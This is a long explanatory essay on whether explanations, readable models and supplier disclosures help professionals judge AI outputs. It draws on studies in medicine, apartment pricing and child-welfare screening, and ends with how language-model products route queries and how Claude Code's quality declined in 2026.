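A local surrogate is a simple formula that imitates the model for patients similar to the one being assessed. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her record, runs them through the model and fits the formula to the results. LIME is the best-known version. The formula can be as readable as a points score, but it depends on how much the software alters the record. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk when a blood marker is below 2.0 and 40% when it is above, and the patient's value is 2.1. If the altered values stay within 0.05 of hers, the prediction never changes, and the formula gives the marker no weight. If they vary by up to 0.5, the formula makes the marker look very important. The doctor sees only one of these formulas, though both fit the copies they were made from.

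For images, the common method is the saliency map, or heat map, which colours the parts of the image where small changes would most affect the output. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, point out that such a map shows which area affected the output but not which feature of that area did. A bright patch over the radiologist's spot would look the same whether the tool had responded to the spot's ragged edge, its density or a surgical clip in front of it.

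Software can also show past cases that resemble the new one. This suits the way many doctors think and lets them compare the images for themselves. How well it works depends heavily on which cases the software selects. In a skin-diagnosis experiment reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the tool showed only images with the same label as its own prediction. If it mistook a mole for a melanoma, the user saw similar melanomas but no harmless moles, however closely they resembled the new one.

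Language models can explain an output with written reasons and citations. A citation, unlike most explanations, leads to something outside the model. A lawyer can read the cited judgment and see whether it supports the claim, regardless of how the model came to cite it. She has to read it because even a real judgment may not say what the model attributes to it. If the model gives reasons without citations, she can check only the argument, and the reasons may omit what actually caused the output. The reasoning that some models write before they answer may also omit the cause.

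### Explanations that are false, and true ones that don't help

Some explanations misdescribe the model. A surrogate does so wherever its simple formula gives a different result from the model. Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research which found that many saliency methods produce maps that don't depend on the underlying model, so a user would learn little from such a map about the tool she is using.

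Written reasons can be even further removed from how the model reached its output. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, one neural network classified the skin image, and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote reasons for the classification. GPT-4V had no part in the decision and could only justify it. In one case, the network mistook an atypical mole for a melanoma, and the text cited the mole's asymmetry, a recognised warning sign of melanoma that atypical moles can also have. The researchers report that GPT-4V rarely invented signs and more often relied on ones that were only partly present or hard to make out.

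An accurate explanation can also fail to reveal an error. If the radiologist's tool wrongly marks an old scar as cancer, the heat map can correctly show that the tool relied on the scar, but it will look just as it would for a real cancer. A heat map is more useful when the tool has relied on something irrelevant, such as a chest drain, but the radiologist still has to notice the drain and realise that it is a bad reason for the output. If the error comes from mislabelled training scans or a threshold that is too low, the map may show no sign of it.

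### The Jabbour study

In the best-known experiment, the model made errors that a heat map could reveal. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. Half of the participants, chosen at random, also received heat maps.

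For three of the six patients, the predictions came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that one such model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. In these cases, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. A clinician who understood the map had good reason to ignore the prediction.

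Without AI, the participants were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The estimated benefit of the heat maps against the biased model was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they could have done slight harm or undone more than half of the loss in accuracy. But the maps clearly did not enable most clinicians to spot the bias and recover their usual accuracy.

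Part of the reason may be that clinicians didn't know what to look for. Healthcare Dive reported that about two thirds of the participants were unaware that models could be biased in this way. Someone who has never heard that a model can pick up a patient's age from an X-ray may not see a bright patch over the bones as a warning sign.

### Accuracy in later experiments

Later research suggests that most of the benefit of an explained prediction comes from the prediction itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 experiments in which people chose between given answers. People who received predictions with explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who received predictions alone by only 0.09. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an explanation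 would do better than about 54% of those who saw only the prediction, compared with 50% if explanations had no benefit.

Even this may overstate the benefit of explanations. Haag also rated how open each experiment was to bias from its design or reporting. The benefit was 0.28 in the experiments most open to bias and 0.05 in those least open to it, and the smaller figure was not statistically significant. Haag did not restrict the analysis to professionals, so it doesn't show whether explanations help clinicians.

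Experiments with practising professionals had similar results, however. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans under three conditions. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's predictions, and 88.5% with saliency maps as well. The gain from adding the maps was not statistically significant. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, eight clinicians chose insulin doses for forty patients, and their accuracy likewise improved only slightly, without reaching significance.

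Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, tested 87 optometrists on decisions about referring patients for glaucoma. The optometrists were right 51% of the time alone and 60% of the time with AI. Adding explanations did not improve their accuracy further, although the AI was right 80% of the time and they therefore had room to improve.

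Averages can hide large differences between people. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days without help and 15.7 days with a model's estimate. When they also saw explanations, which showed parts of training images that the model had found similar, the average error was 14.3 days, not a significant change. Some participants did worse with the explanations than without them. One participant's rate of agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, and another's fell from 97% to 69%. Participants' age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who called the explanations helpful tended to improve, but a hospital would learn who found them helpful only after trying them.

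A study of ten people can easily miss a small benefit, so a non-significant result here doesn't rule one out. The small gains among the neurosurgeons and sonographers are about what one would expect if explanations helped a little on average, as Haag found.

### Reliance on wrong advice

A rise in accuracy doesn't show that explanations help people judge an output. If the optometrists had followed the AI blindly, they would have scored 80% instead of 60%. Anything that makes people follow a good tool more often will raise their average score, whether or not they can tell its good advice from its bad. Researchers can test whether they can only by including cases in which the tool is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but also states that participants saw only correct advice.

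Experiments that include AI errors often find that explanations make those errors more persuasive. Gomez and colleagues found that post hoc explanations led optometrists to follow more of the AI's wrong recommendations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each analysed 80 chest X-rays, some with written explanations, some with saliency maps, and others with both or neither. The written explanations led participants to over-rely on the AI.

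Professional knowledge gives some protection against wrong AI predictions. Xu and colleagues asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from moles. When the AI was right, its prediction raised their accuracy by 8.6 points without an explanation and by 13.4 with written reasons. When it was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without an explanation and by 21.1 with written reasons. The reasons made people follow the AI more whether or not it was right. In a second experiment, 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the doctors' accuracy, with or without written reasons.

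That conclusion is probably too strong. On their own, the doctors put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their scores much. The comparison with 320 medical students is better evidence. The students did the same task and relied on the AI more than the doctors did.

Some evidence favours explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that explanations often increased clinicians' trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones. That could help a hospital department decide whether to use a tool. But the review also found that clinicians often could not reliably tell a correct recommendation from an incorrect one, and that explanations sometimes made them accept more incorrect advice.

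### What professionals say about explanations

Explanations get their best results in studies that ask people for their opinions of them. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a report based on SHAP increased their trust in a model's reading of heartbeats. Their agreement doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong reading.

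The fullest account of such opinions is an interview study, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. They showed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist a prototype that predicts from seven blood values whether a patient with heart failure is about to deteriorate. Everyone saw the same patient and the same prediction, with three explanations:

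- a SHAP bar chart
- a table of counterfactuals, which are small changes to the blood values that would have changed the prediction
- an "anchor", a rule stating conditions on two blood values under which the model predicts a high risk

Twelve of the fifteen participants ranked the SHAP chart first. Participants liked its bars and colours and that they could take it in at a glance, but some also wanted to see the normal range for each value. One cardiologist said that for several values a trend, such as a steep rise, mattered more than a single measurement. The chart could not show trends because the model was trained on individual test results.

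Participants were more divided on the counterfactuals. Some thought these might suggest treatments, and others saw that as a danger. One cardiologist noted that a sodium level in the table would be "incompatible with life", and worried that a colleague might give a transfusion just because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin. Six participants at first read the three alternative scenarios as one patient's results over time. Most participants found the anchor too simple, and the internist said of it, "I already knew that."

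Ten participants said that the SHAP chart agreed with their own view of the case. One had expected a particular heart marker to matter most, and in the chart it did. This agreement is reassuring, but it may also mean that people like an explanation because it repeats what they think. Since the interviews covered a single case, they can't show how the same cardiologists would react to a familiar-looking chart attached to a wrong prediction. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* reports that clinicians also rated SHAP highly and went along with the AI 86% of the time on average, and it suggests that they may have relied on the AI too much.

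Nor do explanations always increase stated trust. The participants in the study by Nicolson and colleagues became slightly more confident in their own estimates after seeing the explanations, but their trust in the model did not change significantly, and if anything it fell. Some found the explanations confusing, or noticed that the model's way of estimating differed from theirs. A clinician can therefore feel surer of a decision without trusting the tool more or being significantly more accurate. (Whether trust needs explanations at all is a question for later.)

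### Were these the wrong explanations?

These experiments may have tested poor explanations. Heat maps are vague, SHAP charts hide interactions between features, and GPT-4V generated justifications for another model's decisions. Better explanations might help people catch errors.

One experiment supports this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned radiologists to different formats of language-model advice and collected 2,020 assessments of patient cases. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses and to more appropriate reliance on the advice. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where some of the researchers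 work, suggests that the steps can make the model's assumptions visible. This is plausible, because a radiologist can check a statement such as "there is fluid at the base of the left lung" against the image, and a bare list of diagnoses contains no such statements.

A better explanation may also make a wrong answer more convincing. In August 2026, *Radiology* published a study by Taehee Lee and colleagues in Seoul. Ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first without help and then with one of two language models, according to RT Medical. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that when the model's reasons were of higher quality, readers rejected correct suggestions less often but accepted incorrect ones more often. Readers with more expertise accepted fewer of the incorrect ones. Better explanations therefore do not reliably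 help professionals judge an output, at least if "better" means that the reasons read well and make medical sense.

Another possible defence is that the explanations did not give users the information they needed. A SHAP chart shows a doctor which inputs mattered, but she may want to know whether the tool is wrong in this case. Changing the type of explanation has not helped much so far. Haag found no significant difference between explanations based on input importance, examples and counterfactuals. Haag thinks these categories are too coarse, and that an explanation works when its form fits the task. That may be true, but it is hard to test until someone can say in advance which form fits which task, because otherwise one can blame any failure on a poor fit.

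Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic who tried out a model that suggests treatments. The psychologists valued graphs of how uncertain each prediction was and lists of the evidence for and against it. An uncertainty graph gives no reason for a prediction, but it comes closer than an explanation to showing a psychologist when to be careful. It could still mislead her, since a model can be confident and wrong. The study recorded what the psychologists said about trust but didn't measure whether they caught more errors.

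The effect of timing is uncertain. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's first. Everyone then made a second decision. The two groups ended up about equally accurate, but the share of doctors classed as "deferential" was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's diagnosis came first with written reasons. The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. This seems a sensible precaution, but the evidence for it is weak. The study counted a doctor as deferential if she was right only in cases where the AI was right, and each doctor saw only two or three cases where the AI was wrong. On a task this hard, a doctor could misdiagnose all of those without deferring to the AI.

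*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) tested an assistant that let people ask questions about a model's decisions instead of only reading explanations. Explanation interfaces improved their understanding and increased their trust, but also made them rely on the system too much. People who scored better on an objective test of which inputs mattered performed better, so real understanding may help, but they also relied on the system more.

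In everyday work, many people don't regularly look at explanations, even when doing so takes little effort. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* describes a hospital scheduling system that used SHAP charts to explain its rosters. After an hour's training, 82 of 156 nurses looked at the charts regularly. The study did not test whether they understood the charts.

Haas and colleagues suggest the more radical change of using a model that people can read, without post hoc explanations, wherever it predicts about as well as an opaque one. The doctor would then see the model itself rather than an explanation that could misdescribe it. This may not make her better at noticing the model's mistakes, which researchers have tested with tasks such as predicting apartment prices.

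## Whether a model simple enough to read is still opaque at work

If complexity causes opacity, professionals who work with a simple model should be able to tell why it gave a result and catch more of its mistakes. Researchers have examined this in experiments on apartment prices and in child-welfare offices in Pennsylvania and Colorado, where staff use risk scores from fairly simple statistical models.

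### Rudin's argument

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for simple models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She calls a model interpretable if its designers have restricted its form so that people can follow it, for instance by limiting it to a few rules or a short points score. For high-stakes decisions, such as those of courts and hospitals, she advises building such a model from the start rather than attaching explanations to an opaque one.

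Part of the argument for readable models is that they need no separate explanation. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, nobody would need the opaque model, so any simpler explanation must differ from it somewhere. If it differs for one patient in ten, the doctor can't tell whether her current patient is one of them.

Rudin argues that simple models are often almost as accurate as complex ones on data in tables, where columns such as age or previous arrests already mean something. She is responding to the usual objection that simple models predict less well. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its maker keeps the formula secret. On records from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with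 two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. Rudin also gives a reason to expect similar results elsewhere. When data are noisy, many different models fit them about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes some simple ones.

For professionals, the most important part of the argument for readable models is that they show what a score leaves out. A judge with additional information about a defendant needs to know whether the score already includes it, or she may count the same fact twice. The radiologist could take off 15 points for a blurred edge only because she knew what the 15 points were for. A readable model also makes it easier to spot data entry errors, such as a mistyped number of previous arrests.

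All this makes a strong case that professionals could understand a simple model, but it doesn't establish that they will judge its outputs better when they do.

### The apartment-price experiments

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, recruited online. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments using a model that added up weighted inputs. For some, the model had two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area; for others, it had eight. Some saw the model's weights, while others saw only its prediction. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences in participants' behaviour had to come almost entirely from how the model was presented.

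In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. For each of twelve new apartments, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so it was less opaque to them in that sense. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box followed theirs. On ordinary apartments, following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the participants.

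The last two apartments exposed a flaw in the model, which added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see the weights, including that $350,000, corrected the overestimate less than people who couldn't. The researchers found the same in a second experiment, in which they divided the prices by ten in case New York prices had confused people.

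The researchers suspected that information overload kept participants who were studying the weights from noticing the odd combination of rooms. But these participants could also guess the model's excessive price, and they may instead have stuck close to it because they had written it down. In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments themselves before they heard about the model, and those who saw the weights no longer did worse.

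The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. The researchers dropped the step of guessing the model's prediction, and showed half the participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the weights again led people to correct the model less when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

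This is good evidence that the weights drew people's attention away from the apartment. "Overload" seems a strong word for a model with two inputs, but it fits the eight-input model better. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights did worst even on ordinary apartments, both at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating prices.

The participants were not professionals. They received a flat payment of $1 to $2.50 and were not accountable for their estimates. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom apartment without a prompt, and someone who used the model every day would soon stop studying the weights. So the experiments may exaggerate the harm of showing the weights to people at work, but they give no evidence of a benefit.

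Being able to read the model did help in one case. The researchers designed the odd apartments by looking at the model's weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. They found this flaw because they could read the model, had time to think about it and were looking for mistakes. The participants could read it too, but they were busy pricing an apartment.

### What child-welfare screeners knew about their tool

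In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and recommend whether the county should investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. Since August 2016, screeners have also had a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses county records about the people in the report.

The first version combined two models (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*). One estimated the chance that a court would remove the child from home, and the other estimated the chance of a new report about the child. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child in the family. The county replaced this version in December 2018 (Allegheny County, 2019, *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*). Later versions predict only removal.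 In preparing the second version, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues explored logistic and lasso regression (2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). A later evaluation labels the score "LASSO" (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2023, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*).

A lasso model is a weighted sum, like the points score for the spot on the lung. When fitting it, the software penalises the total size of the weights, so an input that adds little accuracy gets a weight of zero and drops out. The developers convert the sum into a probability and divide the cases into twenty groups, from lowest to highest risk. The model is simple in form but can still be long. The original analysis drew on about 800 items of data, and Rudin would probably want a much shorter model.

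*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) draws on about 37.5 hours of observations and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. The tool showed them a score, or a message with a default decision, but no reasons. Most of the staff had used it for years, but few could remember being told which data it used or how it weighted them. The county deliberately told its screeners little about the tool, for fear that they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted, although it had published more detailed documentation online.

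The screeners tried to work out for themselves how the tool scored reports. They bet on what the next score would be, and they reran the tool with a family member left out to compare the results. From this they learned, correctly, that earlier reports and very young children tend to raise the score. But they also believed that more people in a report meant a higher score, though the weight for the number of children was negative. Some thought the current allegation made little or no difference, though the tool had used the allegation's general type since 2018. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and a screener compared using the tool to "religious faith".

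The mathematics did not make this necessary. The mistake about the number of children could have been corrected in a minute with a printed list of the largest weights, each marked plus or minus.

In one case, a screener believed that a score was high mainly because the records included the child's father, who was in jail and had no contact with the child. The staff overrode the score. With a list of the model's weights, they could have subtracted the father's contribution, as Rudin recommends, and seen what risk remained. Another screener asked for a way to remove factors from the score and see what was left. Rerunning the tool gave a rough answer, but bigger changes to the inputs would have made the official record less accurate.

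Knowing the model's weights also would not have told screeners how to act on its scores. The tool predicts whether a child will leave home for foster care within two years, while screeners mainly want to know whether the child is safe now. Its designers chose the longer period to complement the screeners' focus, but the screeners didn't know how to combine the two. A supervisor described high scores for teenagers whose only reported problem was missing school. A screener pointed out that the county's own involvement raises the risk of removal, "because we're the only ones that can remove the children".

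Some staff said they occasionally followed high scores against their own judgment because managers reviewed how often they overrode the tool. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation, then changed one because of a high score while they were watching.

### What screeners did with wrong scores

For part of the tool's early use, a software fault made some of its scores wrong. Certain database queries returned zero when they should have returned a larger count or a "yes", and the model computed its scores from those zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with decisions on 11,802 reports, some of which predated the tool. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

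The screeners' decisions matched the recalculated scores more closely than the scores they saw on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigators' later decisions supported the screeners' choices. Among the families investigated in this range, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose risk the tool had understated, and for 15% of the others.

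Screeners also resisted some scores that were too high. A high enough removal score made an investigation "mandatory", which meant that a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the report. The office investigated 66% of the cases with this label, but only 57% of those that had received it by mistake. (Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives a similar overall figure, 61%, for a slightly longer period.)

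The screeners could have corrected for the fault without detecting it, because they could read the family's records directly and had spoken to the caller. If the tool understated a family's risk because it missed part of their history, a screener who ignored the score and read the file would have made the same decision as one who had noticed the error. The screeners did give the score some weight, since the investigation rate for cases that the correct score would have labelled mandatory rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards. They did so without knowing the reasons for the score, and they avoided many of its errors by using their own evidence.

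A readable display might have protected them better. If the screen had shown "previous reports: 0" for a family with a thick file, the screener could have seen at once that something was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this possible, but also suggest that screeners might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the file. They point out that these screeners had learned to judge cases before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may be less practised at reading the records.

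### Three studies in Colorado

A score can improve decisions even when nobody explains it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a field experiment in a Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports to investigate. The experiment covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020 and randomized which households' scores the teams could see. The tool's developers had considered more complex models but chose a lasso because it ran faster.

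The teams knew what data the tool used and what it predicted, but nobody told them why a particular score was high or low. The model was simple enough to publish, but its users could not read it because an agreement between the designers and the county kept the list of inputs selected by the lasso confidential. The full list of possible inputs was public.

When the scores were available, children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families overall, and they didn't simply pursue the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score led them to pay more attention to family structure and to changes in a family's circumstances. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the result for the index is only just significant and the researchers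 had chosen its six components in advance but not how to combine them. The experiment also had no group that saw the weights, so it can't show whether reasons for the scores would have helped further.

The second study found less influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed transcripts of similar meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a lasso model with 460 inputs. The transcripts cover 207 reports, a random subset of which went to teams with access to the score. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score. The researchers found only two cases in which the score changed the decision, one with a score of 16 and the other with a score of 20.

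Caseworkers accepted without question scores that agreed with their own judgment. They ignored scores in the middle of the range, such as a 12 that one of them called "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted them, they usually explained it away, for example by saying that the tool put too much weight on a family's history or on alcohol. The researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions (coefficient −0.02 per point, standard error 0.04). The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate influence, since the odds of an investigation could be up to about 1.8 times as high for a family scoring ten points higher.

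The caseworkers were rationalizing scores from a formula they had not seen. Some expected parents' criminal records to raise the score, but this tool didn't use them. The staff had received three hours of training, which covered the data sources. Some admitted they hadn't read the training materials, so evidently staff don't always learn what their employer discloses.

Even the scale was easy to misread. In both counties the screen showed how likely removal was at each score, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Someone who knew only that 15 is three quarters of the way up the scale could easily assume a much higher risk.

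The two studies are compatible. Grimon and Mills could detect a small average improvement among thousands of children, while a shift in attention that rarely reversed a decision would be hard to find in 207 transcripts. The teams in their experiment also seem to have known more about the tool's inputs than the caseworkers in Douglas County. This may have helped them use it, but the counties differed in other ways.

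MIT News' *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers* describes a third Colorado project, in which researchers studied what screeners wanted to know. The researchers built several displays for a model with more than 100 inputs. More than 90% of the screeners found one display in particular useful, a bar chart of each factor's contribution to the score. The screeners cared more about which factors had affected the prediction than about how the model computed it, and even a simple model confused them if its inputs were not named in plain language.

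Even with plain names, the charts could be confusing because they compared each family with the average in a database of abuse and neglect cases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each earlier report adds 0.2 to the model's sum and that the average family in the database has five. A family with three earlier reports then gets 0.2 × (3 − 5) = −0.4, and the chart shows those reports as lowering the risk. The arithmetic is correct and easy to check, but a screener might reasonably conclude that the model was broken. As with explanations of complex models, the screeners' approval doesn't show that the charts improved their decisions. The researchers still planned to test whether they did.

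### What an employer could disclose

A supporter of Rudin could fairly reply that none of these offices tried what she recommends. Their models were simple in form but had hundreds of possible inputs, and the screeners received a score without the formula. The cases show that simplicity is not enough to remove opacity at work, but they don't show that it is useless. Allegheny County could still give its screeners the weights, which, together with a family's data, would fully explain that family's score. A hospital that uses a deep network can't give its staff such an explanation.

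How much this would help depends on the length of the list. A screener could memorise three rules. With a hundred weights, she would need software to pick out the most important ones, and she would again be reading a summary. But the software could show exactly how much of the sum the summary left out.

None of these studies tested professionals who had a short formula, time to learn it and some cases in which it was wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed a formula to non-professionals, and the counties gave professionals only the score. The claim that readable models help professionals catch errors is therefore plausible but untested.

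In a 2024 summary of research on such tools, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledged that staff had little understanding of how the tool calculated its scores. It planned a training module on how the tool works and individual feedback for screeners who override it. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues, 2022) had outlined similar exercises, in which screeners would practise on past cases with immediate feedback or guess scores and learn how close they were, as they already did for fun. But the researchers expected that designing the training with screeners would also reveal a need for different tools. Even a screener who has mastered the formula gets a two-year forecast when she has to decide whether a child is safe tonight.

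## What suppliers add, change and withhold

The child-welfare tools in Pennsylvania and Colorado each applied a formula to records. A product built on a large language model has more parts. Its supplier writes instructions for the model, connects it to documents and other software, and decides which version answers a given question. The supplier can change any of these overnight without retraining the model, so a strange answer may have a cause that nobody would find by studying the model's internals.

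### One question through a language-model product

Suppose a lawyer asks her firm's AI assistant whether a company can stop a former employee from joining a competitor. She types 20 words, but the model may receive several thousand.

The product first adds the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the supplier, the firm or both. These might cover tone, length and subjects to avoid. The model processes the instructions and the question as a single sequence of tokens, so an instruction to be brief can affect the answer as much as anything the lawyer typed.

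Next, the product searches the firm's files. A common method splits documents into passages and converts each passage, along with the question, into a list of numbers that roughly represents its meaning. It then ranks the passages by their similarity to the question and sends only the top few to the model. Suppose the product sends five passages, and the fifth has a similarity of 0.81. A recent judgment that overturned the older ones scores 0.80, so the model never receives it and may reason sensibly from law that no longer applies.

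A router may then choose between a cheap, fast model and a slower, better one, and set how long the model can reason. It could classify a short legal question as easy even when the law involved is difficult.

The model may respond with a tool call, which is a request for the product to do something, such as search a database of judgments. The product runs the search, adds the results to the text and calls the model again, sometimes dozens of times for one question. If the database fails to respond, the model may answer without it. Separate filters check the question and the draft answer, and can block either one or pass the question to another model. The lawyer finally gets an answer, perhaps with a summary of the model's reasoning. (Even the full reasoning may omit what caused the answer.)

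Products differ in what they reveal, but a typical arrangement looks like this:

| Step | What the supplier can see | What the firm can see | What the lawyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Its own instructions | The firm's additions, seldom the rest | Usually nothing |
| Retrieved passages | Logs, if the contract allows | The files, and often the search logs | Passages cited in the answer, not those that just missed |
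| Choice of model | The routing rules and each choice | Sometimes a model name in a log | Sometimes a model name |
| Tool calls | The requests and results | Often a log | Often a list of searches, seldom the full results |
| Filters | The rules and scores | Sometimes a notice | A refusal, a notice or nothing |
| Reasoning | The full text | A summary at most | A summary or nothing |

Often one company sells the legal software and another makes the model. The software company may know little more than the law firm does about what happens at the model maker.

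Suppose the lawyer later finds that the answer left out the recent judgment. The search may have missed it, the model may have dropped it to keep the answer short, the router may have picked a weaker model, or a database query may have failed. She can't tell which from the answer alone, though the firm's technical staff could rule out the search as the cause in minutes by checking which passages the product retrieved. Asking again may not help either. Language models usually pick each token at random from the more likely candidates, so the answer can vary even when nothing has changed.

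It is just as hard for her to tell whether the product has got worse. Suppose the share of answers with a serious omission rises from 10% to 15% (invented numbers). She would have to grade about 680 answers from before the change and 680 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise with a standard statistical test.

### The same model in two products

In March and April 2026, many programmers complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and editing software, had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes, none of which altered the model. The company's API, which lets other software use the same models directly, was unaffected.

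On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default setting for how long the model reasons, because long reasoning made the screen look frozen. On March 26, it changed the product to delete old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug made the product keep deleting it at every later turn, so the model kept editing code without a record of why it had made its earlier edits. On April 16, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more. When its engineers later tested individual lines in the prompt, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

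A programmer could therefore have received worse answers in Claude Code than a colleague who asked the same model the same question through the API. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that even among Claude Code users, the symptoms depended on when they used the tool and which features they relied on. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in code quality. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%, because Anthropic used a different test and its figure concerned only the system prompt.

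Anthropic began investigating in early March but did not publish its explanation until April 23, seven weeks after the first change. Its staff could not reproduce the problems at first, so for some weeks even the people with the most access could not explain the decline. Many employees used a different build from the public one, and even when they tested the public build, an unrelated change to the display suppressed the bug in most sessions.

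Anthropic had announced the first change in a dialog box. But one user on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, wrote that they learned about the new default only after the output "nosedived", and that they lost perhaps a day's work. A member of the Claude Code team, posting there as bcherny, explained how users could restore the old setting. Anthropic later reported that most users had kept the lower default even after it added more notices.

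A dispute in the same discussion was harder to settle. It concerned a change to Claude Code, which had stopped displaying the model's reasoning by default. A programmer posting as "noxa" analysed saved logs and concluded that Anthropic was cutting the model's reasoning for subscribers to about a tenth, and hiding it so that nobody would notice. According to bcherny, hiding the reasoning changed only the display and made the product faster. The logs no longer contained the reasoning, so noxa had to rely on indirect signs, such as how many files the model read for each one it edited. Many users lacked even that evidence, because the tool deleted logs after 20 days unless the user changed a setting.

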